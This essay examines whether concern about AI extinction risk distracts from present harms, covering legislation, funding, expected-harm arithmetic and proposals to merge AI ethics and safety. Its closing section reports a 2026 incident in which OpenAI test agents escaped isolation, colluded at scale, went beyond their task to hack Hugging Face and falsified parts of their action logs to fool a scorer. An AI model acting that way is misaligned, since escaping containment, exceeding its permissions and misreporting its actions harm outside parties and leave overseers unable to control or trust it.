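An experiment on the public can't settle how politicians spend their time, because politicians don't simply follow public concern. ControlAI, a campaign group with three full-time staff, persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures. PauseAI, which campaigns against extinction risk, drew about 300 people to its biggest protest yet in February 2026. A small group can evidently win lawmakers' attention without a mass following. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats Hoes and Gilardi's finding as evidence about individuals that doesn't settle what happens to funding and regulation. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

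The open letter and the extinction statement of spring 2023 provide a rough natural experiment. If the distraction claim is true, interest in present harms should have fallen afterwards. Google search interest rose for 11 of 14 topics connected with AI ethics, including "algorithmic bias" and the AI Now Institute, compared with the months after ChatGPT's release. Critics of the warnings, such as Emily Bender, gained Twitter followers faster than before.

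ChatGPT had made people more curious about AI in general, which could hide some displacement. A simple statistical model that allows for this general interest gives mixed results. For each standard deviation (SD) rise in searches about existential risk, searches for Bender tended to rise by 0.4 SD and those for Buolamwini's organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League, by 0.3 SD. Searches about copyright tended to fall by 0.3 SD and those about AI ethics by 0.1 SD. The other ten topics had no clear link. Perhaps the quarrel itself brought Bender publicity. The model can't exclude other influences, such as a lawsuit in the news, so it is weak evidence for either side.

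*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also questions the critics' frequent argument that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment, which then draw attention away from present harms. ChatGPT could have caused the investment boom, and the boom could have caused the fear. The paper accepts, however, that technology executives may well distract from present harms when they resist regulation and recommend that companies regulate themselves.

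Governments' responses in 2023 offer evidence both for and against the distraction claim. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the safety of powerful models, and Buolamwini herself called it "quite comprehensive". The AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November gives the claim more support. Three of its four roundtables on risks were about subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers said that other international processes and national governments were better placed to handle those problems, which is a reasonable division of labour only if those bodies do handle them.

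Some politicians have resisted a shift in attention toward long-term risk. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a committee of Britain's House of Lords said that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, such as cyberattacks and child sexual exploitation material.

### Laws passed side by side

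More recent laws don't fit the distraction claim well. In its 2025 session, California passed both a law on companion chatbots that includes protections for children and the first American law aimed at developers of frontier models, the most capable AI systems. The frontier law requires companies to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. New York enacted a frontier law that December, a month after its rules for companion chatbots took effect. In July 2026 Illinois added a requirement for yearly independent audits of frontier developers.

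When only one kind of law has been enacted, it has often been the kind aimed at present harms rather than the kind AI safety advocates wanted. California's governor vetoed a stronger bill on frontier AI models in 2024, the same month he signed several laws against deepfakes. In 2025 Congress passed a law against sharing intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones, but by mid-2026 it had passed nothing comparable on frontier models.

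These laws are consistent with the view in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* that concern about one harm from AI tends to support action on others. They don't prove it, because nobody knows which bills legislators would have taken up if they had never heard of extinction risk. California passes hundreds of laws a year and can easily fit in two more on AI. Congress passes far fewer, so there is more competition for its time. The examples also concern chatbots and children, and a legislature could pass both kinds of law without regulating police face searches or benefit fraud software.

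Industry is a more obvious obstacle to laws on either present harms or long-term risks. A $125 million political fund backed by leading figures in AI has campaigned against the sponsor of New York's frontier AI law, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies welcome talk of catastrophe because it distracts from present harms. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, ending its provisions on both discrimination and the testing of powerful models. That December he set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws.

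### Money and researchers

Grants to AI ethics organisations continued after the warnings of 2023. The Ford Foundation had awarded the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021. In August 2023 it awarded the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Ford's support for Timnit Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. Foundations take months to decide, so grants made that summer could have reflected earlier priorities. But the $500 million Humanity AI coalition announced its plans more than two years after the extinction statement, which gave funders ample time to change their priorities.

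Whether AI safety takes money from work on present harms depends on what its donors would otherwise have funded. The largest donor, Coefficient Giving, also funds global health and farm animal welfare, and its spending on AI safety seems more likely to reduce funding for those causes than for audits of police software. Money for work on present harms can also come from outside AI. According to Waging Nonviolence, campaigns about data centres and AI receive over a third of the Climate Emergency Fund's 2026 grants. If those grants displaced anything, it was other climate campaigning.

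There is less evidence about how researchers spend their time. AI ethics kept its share of conference papers while AI safety grew, so safety does not seem to have drawn researchers away from ethics. Ethics might still have grown faster if fewer new students had chosen safety.

The claim that concern about long-term risk crowds out work on present harms is most plausible where one organisation funds work on both from a single budget. Britain's AI Security Institute dropped bias from its remit in 2025, but the new remit still covered other present-day harms, such as fraud.

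## The arguments about which risks should come first

People can agree on how much harm digital technology does, and on how little AI safety does about some of it, and still disagree about what safety researchers should do next. Much of that disagreement is about how to weigh documented harm against a catastrophe that may never happen.

### Known harms against conjecture

Richards and colleagues want society to deal first with the suffering that existing technology can cause. Researchers have measured such harms and proposed remedies, whereas forecasts about AI become less reliable the further ahead they reach. Richards and colleagues compare rogue AI to an asteroid strike, which could also wipe out humanity but gets little money because it is improbable and other problems are more pressing. They also expect plenty of warning, because an AI could do without people only once machines ran the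 mines, power stations, chip factories and shipping, and people could step in at every stage before then. They would continue some research on extinction risk but not make it a global priority.

Brauner and Chan doubt there is time to wait for the warning. They argue that even if AI systems smarter than people are a couple of decades away, that is not long to build international rules and the bodies to enforce them.

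A more technical objection is that nobody knows the probability of extinction. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) points out that an insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can estimate the chance of a huge asteroid strike from thousands of small ones and some physics. There are no past cases of extinction caused by AI and no reliable theory of it, so forecasters can offer only their judgement. Participants in a forecasting tournament in late 2022 spent months trying to persuade one another, but the median AI expert still put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median forecasting specialist put it at 0.38%. A fairly high estimate among the experts (12%) was at least a hundred times a fairly low one among the specialists.

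A forecaster who habitually exaggerates rare dangers could still have an excellent track record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show which of them was better.

Molly Hickman of the forecasting site Metaculus replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024) that stating beliefs as probabilities makes forecasters accountable and can complement other tools, such as scenario planning. That is a good defence of forecasting AI progress, which Narayanan and Kapoor also support, but nobody can build a track record of forecasting extinction. They conclude that governments should choose policies that would help even if the risk of extinction were negligible, and should not restrict AI development. They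 add that restrictions would probably make extinction more likely. A commenter on the essay objected that this is a confident claim about a risk nobody can estimate.

### A worked example of expected harm

People insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen, because a fire would ruin them. In the same way, the usual reply to the demand for certainty is that what matters is expected harm, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. To compare two ways of spending money, a funder also needs to know how much of the risk the money would remove:

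expected lives saved = probability of catastrophe × share of the risk removed × lives at stake

Suppose a funder has $10 million, and that spending it on how chatbots respond to people in crisis would save 100 lives. Suppose AI also has a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people this century, and that $10 million of safety research would remove one part in 100,000 of that risk. The research would save an expected 0.01 × 0.00001 × 8 billion = 800 lives, eight times as many as the chatbot work. These numbers are invented, and the next table shows the results when the two least certain ones are ten times higher or lower.

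| Probability of catastrophe | Research removes 1 part in 10,000 | 1 part in 100,000 | 1 part in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80,000 | 8,000 | 800 |
| 1% | 8,000 | 800 | 80 |
| 0.1% | 800 | 80 | 8 |

Safety research saves more than 100 expected lives in six of the nine cases and fewer in the other three. A tenfold cut in either number would bring the middle case below 100. The tournament's estimates cover the whole range of rows, and nobody has measured how much of the risk a given sum would remove. The figure of 100 lives for work on chatbots is also uncertain, and if it were 1,000, that work would save more lives than safety research does in the middle case. The table also leaves out the possibility that some attempts to reduce the risk would increase it, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions to do.

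If a funder thinks all nine cases are equally likely, their average of about 11,000 lives clearly favors safety research, but 81% of that average comes from the most extreme case, in the top left. Bates warns in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that averages mislead when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. Bates's best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is about 1.6%.

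Critics cannot easily dismiss the extreme case by calling it unlikely, however. If it has even a 1 in 800 chance of being right, it alone contributes 100 expected lives, as many as the work on chatbots would save. A critic has to be very confident that the case is wrong, or reject comparing expected lives saved as a way to decide.

Many critics reject this reasoning. Richards and colleagues compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a small chance of eternal damnation outweighs any earthly sacrifice. If extinction is an infinite loss, any chance of it above zero makes the expected loss infinite, so any extinction risk would become the top priority, however improbable. The comparison works against people who treat extinction as infinitely bad, but the example above counts only the 8 billion people alive today and still favours safety research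 in most cases.

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, object that such sums can override every present concern once they include future generations. If there will be 1,000 future people for each person alive now, even the smallest number in the table rises from 8 to 8,000. They also object that the method doesn't account for rights, and argue that a benefit to one person doesn't justify violating another's rights.

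The objection about rights is stronger against governments than against charities. A police force can't excuse a wrongful arrest by pointing to the country's spending on alignment research. A foundation that funds alignment research instead of police audits did not make the arrest, and it has to choose among good causes.

### When everything is at stake

Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, gave the simplest argument for putting extinction first. Asked by an interviewer about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he answered that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". Geoffrey Hinton told *Rolling Stone* that the possibility that digital intelligence would replace people as the most intelligent beings was a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination. Silva and Oduro quote both men as examples of how AI safety dismisses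 present harms.

Tegmark is right that extinction would end every other problem, but the same reasoning would justify ignoring any present harm, including cancer. It also doesn't establish that AI should come before nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, which might also kill everyone. Choosing among them requires estimating how likely each is and what can be done about it. The part of Tegmark's answer that needs evidence is his added claim that extinction was not in the very distant future.

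Hinton compared only how serious the two threats are. Even if he is right, it doesn't follow that the next researcher should work on the larger one. In the worked example, extinction would kill 80 million times as many people as the work on chatbots would save, but the chatbot work is still the better choice in a third of the cases.

### Justice and power

The people software already harms are often people society was already treating badly. Some argue that asking them to wait while researchers protect everyone from a possible disaster adds to the injustice. Bristow and colleagues trace part of the dispute to a difference in values. AI ethics tends to give extra weight to people who bear most of society's burdens, while AI safety tends to seek the greatest benefit for the greatest number, including future generations.

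Giving extra weight to the worst off doesn't automatically favour work on present harms, because extinction would kill them too. Suppose the funder in the example counts each badly-off person's life as ten, and all 100 people the chatbot work would save are badly off. That work then counts as saving 1,000 lives. But if a tenth of the world's population is equally badly off, the same weighting raises the figure for safety research from 800 to 1,520, so it still comes out ahead.

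Silva and Oduro focus more on who decides what counts as a catastrophe than on how much weight each risk should get. They draw on the writer Sylvia Wynter, who argued that the modern West treats the white, middle-class man as if he represented all of humanity. Silva and Oduro reason that slavery and colonialism were catastrophes for the people who suffered them, so a field that reserves the word for threats to everyone has already decided whose suffering can be catastrophic. They also rely on Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who in 2024 traced much of AI safety's thinking to the eugenics movement through a group of ideologies that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism.

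AI safety researchers call the charge about eugenics unfair. Bristow and colleagues report that some people outside the field also think the charge lumps together distinct ideas, and that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else advocates of prevention believe. An idea's origins don't settle whether it is true, but they can suggest where to look for blind spots. A community drawn mostly from a few elite universities may well fail to notice harms its members never experience.

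The other part of the argument is about companies' incentives. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, wrote in Undark in 2023 that AI companies have to do far less about a distant threat than about bias, lost jobs or pollution, which are expensive to fix. He predicted that they would respond to extinction risk with vague papers, workshops and donations to friendly laboratories. Warnings of doom are also good marketing, because they imply that the technology is powerful. Loi and colleagues add that extinction risk doesn't endanger profits, since companies can carry on as before if AI stays under control, and profits won't matter if it doesn't.

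Brauner and Chan reply that most of the people who signed the extinction statement, themselves included, were academics who didn't work for the industry. Calo agrees that most of the signatories he knows are sincere. That answers the accusation of a deliberate ploy, but sincere warnings can still be useful to a company, depending on how governments respond. A workshop costs a company almost nothing. A legal duty to report accidents or admit auditors costs more, and leading figures in AI have paid for a campaign against the sponsor of one such law.

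### Who else is doing the work

Effective altruists advise people to look for important problems that few others are working on, because an extra person usually achieves more there. By this reasoning, a specialist in AI alignment will achieve more by continuing to work on it, because lawyers, regulators and ethics researchers already deal with AI's present harms. The organisers of the 2023 AI Safety Summit gave a similar reason for spending most of its sessions on extreme risks.

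The research literature gives this argument little support in the case of surveillance. Silva and Oduro counted conference papers and found that ethics papers on surveillance and policing were about as rare as safety papers on the most feared dangers, such as scheming. Both subjects are neglected on this measure. However, the count leaves out preprints and the work of the journalists, civil liberties groups and government testers who have produced most of the evidence on face searches.

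Alignment researchers can better justify leaving surveillance to others by pointing to their skills than to how neglected each problem is, because their training does little to help prevent wrongful arrests. That reason does not apply to funders, who can hire lawyers and auditors as easily as programmers.

However, if safety specialists left the problem of manipulation by chatbots to others, many of the people who now study it would stop. Much of the best evidence comes from AI companies, Britain's AI Security Institute and researchers such as Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. These groups have the models, and in some cases the conversation records, that outsiders lack.

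The case for specialising was also stronger when AI safety was tiny. Bristow and colleagues reported in 2024 that some people in the field disputed that it had more resources than AI ethics. That position is hard to defend now that safety has large funders and more conference papers than ethics. A bigger field can spare some people to work on present harms with less disruption to its main work.

### Early cases of the same failure

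The choice between present and future harms matters less if work on one also helps with the other. Russell offers one version of this idea when he treats social media as an existing example of misaligned optimisation. Harding and Kirk-Giannini give the example of language models, which produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both were in their training text.

Brauner and Chan propose measures that should help with both present-day harms and future risks. They want independent audits, which have already revealed bias in facial recognition and might one day detect a system evading human control. They also want more public oversight of computing power and data, human control over critical decisions, and a larger share of spending to go toward safety and social effects.

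Some measures that help with one problem hinder work on the other. Richards and colleagues give the example of restricting the free release of AI models, which might keep a dangerous system from spreading but could also make AI less transparent and strengthen monopolies.

Fixing present systems may also teach researchers little about controlling much more capable ones. Once outsiders noticed that health-care software was underestimating Black patients' needs, they and the manufacturer could greatly reduce the bias. The software didn't hide the error or resist the change. A capable system that behaved well only under observation would pose a different problem. Experience with social media feeds and health-care software might even make engineers overconfident about controlling such a system.

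This reply also counts against much of AI safety's own research, because most of that research consists of experiments on existing models. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that such research reduces future catastrophes only if its lessons carry over to later systems. A safety researcher who assumes that findings about interpretability will carry over needs a reason not to assume the same of findings about sycophancy, which occurs in the same models.

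### Harms that add up

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, connects present and future harms differently. She argues that most writing on existential risk assumes a "decisive" catastrophe, a sudden event such as a superintelligent system taking over. She contrasts this with "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society over time until some event causes an irreversible collapse.

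She lists seven kinds of social risk that could contribute:

- manipulation
- misinformation
- malicious use, such as cyberattacks
- leaks of private or protected information
- discrimination and hate speech
- surveillance and the loss of trust
- environmental damage and lost jobs

Each harm could make the others worse. As institutions, markets and trust become more fragile, a modest shock could set off failures that spread from one to another. Loi and colleagues suggest a similar sequence, in which human rights violations erode democracy, and weakened democracies then fail to cooperate against threats to human survival.

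If Kasirzadeh is right, even someone who cares only about extinction has a reason to work on misinformation or surveillance. She calls for a different approach to governing existential risk, because measures aimed only at superintelligence would not address how these problems could lead to disaster.

The hypothesis needs evidence that these harms compound faster than societies adapt to them, and that the collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh doesn't try to locate the critical thresholds, and Loi and colleagues acknowledge that their version needs empirical research. Estimates of accumulative risk are therefore no easier to defend than estimates of a sudden takeover, so a critic who dismisses takeover as conjecture can't consistently treat accumulative collapse as established.

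Accumulative risk also doesn't make every present harm a priority. Propaganda in many elections could plausibly weaken a society's ability to govern itself, but a false match that sends one innocent woman to jail for six months will not cause civilisation to collapse. She still deserves help, but if present harms matter only because they contribute to extinction, there is no reason to help her.

### Should there be two fields?

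Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the division itself is a mistake and want "AI safety" to cover all research on reducing harm from AI. They think a definition of the term should explain what the field's typical projects have in common, and that using it should help reduce harm.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that a definition limited to future catastrophes does badly on the first test, because most safety research consists of experiments on existing models and applies to ordinary harms too. They argue that it also does badly on the second, because it leads people to pass over some useful projects automatically and keeps experts on discrimination or privacy out of policy discussions about "safety". It also lets companies talk about distant dangers while they resist effective regulation. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want both kinds of research to appear at the same conferences, and they want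 AI companies to stop running separate ethics and safety teams.

They consider the worry that catastrophic risk would get too little attention in a merged field. They answer that it would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first if working on it proved to be the best way to reduce harm. They suspect that other work would reduce harm more.

The trouble with that answer is that competing on merit requires a way to measure it. In the worked example, the estimated benefit of safety research ranges from 8 lives to 80,000. Reviewers comparing that with a well-documented improvement in hospital software might choose the software every time, because they could be sure of the result. A separate field protects work on dangers that are hard to measure, and it lets researchers train for problems that ordinary product testing doesn't cover, such as a system that tries to deceive its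 testers. Medicine has many specialties for similar reasons, and specializing in one disease doesn't imply that others are unimportant.

AI ethics could lose something in a merger too. Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that questions about who holds power legitimately, or how to do justice to someone wronged by an automated decision, are not mainly about reducing harm. Much of the work on these questions would fall outside AI safety as they define it.

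A field devoted to catastrophic risks could avoid some confusion by putting "catastrophic" in its name and leaving the word "safety" for the whole range of harms. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would still object, because they oppose a separate discipline under any name. But the change would address their most practical concern, that a government which sets up an "AI safety" body may consult only people who work on catastrophic risks. No definition of "safety" would settle which risks should come first, because even a merged field would have to divide its money between police audits and alignment.

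### Does "speculative" still fit?

Critics of AI safety often call the risks it studies speculative. Calo wrote in 2023 that there was no obvious path from the models of the time to an AI that could "form a hostile intent or circumvent our every effort to contain it". In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

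Two researchers from the independent evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises, some of which, by mistake, were impossible to complete. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 took part in the attack.

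METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, whereas early reports had suggested that they wanted to steal the answers. The agents already had a way to work out the answers, but believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so they could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

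Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the others. Many recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined in anyway. In about 7% of the records METR examined, agents falsified part of the log of their own actions. These falsifications were small tests meant to fool the scorer, not people, though METR could not rule out that it had missed better-hidden cases.

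Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected in NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* (2026) that talk of rogue AI spares the company blame. He said that people at OpenAI chose to switch off safeguards and the system followed its instructions. He is right about the safeguards, but METR later found that many of the agents knew they were going beyond what anyone had asked, which makes it hard to maintain that they were only following instructions. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, told NPR that no language model had previously shown so much autonomy in a hacking operation. The company can be to blame even if the agents were out of its control.

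Scientific American describes the disclosed damage as limited and quotes the security researcher Joshua Saxe as saying that AI safety is "no longer an academic topic". Agents have now done several things that critics used to call hypothetical: they pursued a goal nobody had given them, escaped containment, cooperated on a large scale and tampered with records of their actions. OpenAI had already released one of the models involved.

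Extinction from AI remains conjecture. The agents showed no wish to harm people, and Hugging Face cut off their access within days. METR didn't investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether it was part of a wider pattern. In the worked example, the break-in is a reason to give less weight to the lowest probability of catastrophe, but nobody can say how much less.

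The break-in also weakens the assurance that people will get a clear warning and act on it. OpenAI has said agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, two months before the attack. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, but didn't learn that the agents were OpenAI's until the week after it announced the break-in.

The argument that documented harms should come before conjecture now supports AI safety work too. In one documented case, AI agents escaped a test and attacked another company, and preventing a repeat is a central part of what AI safety researchers do.
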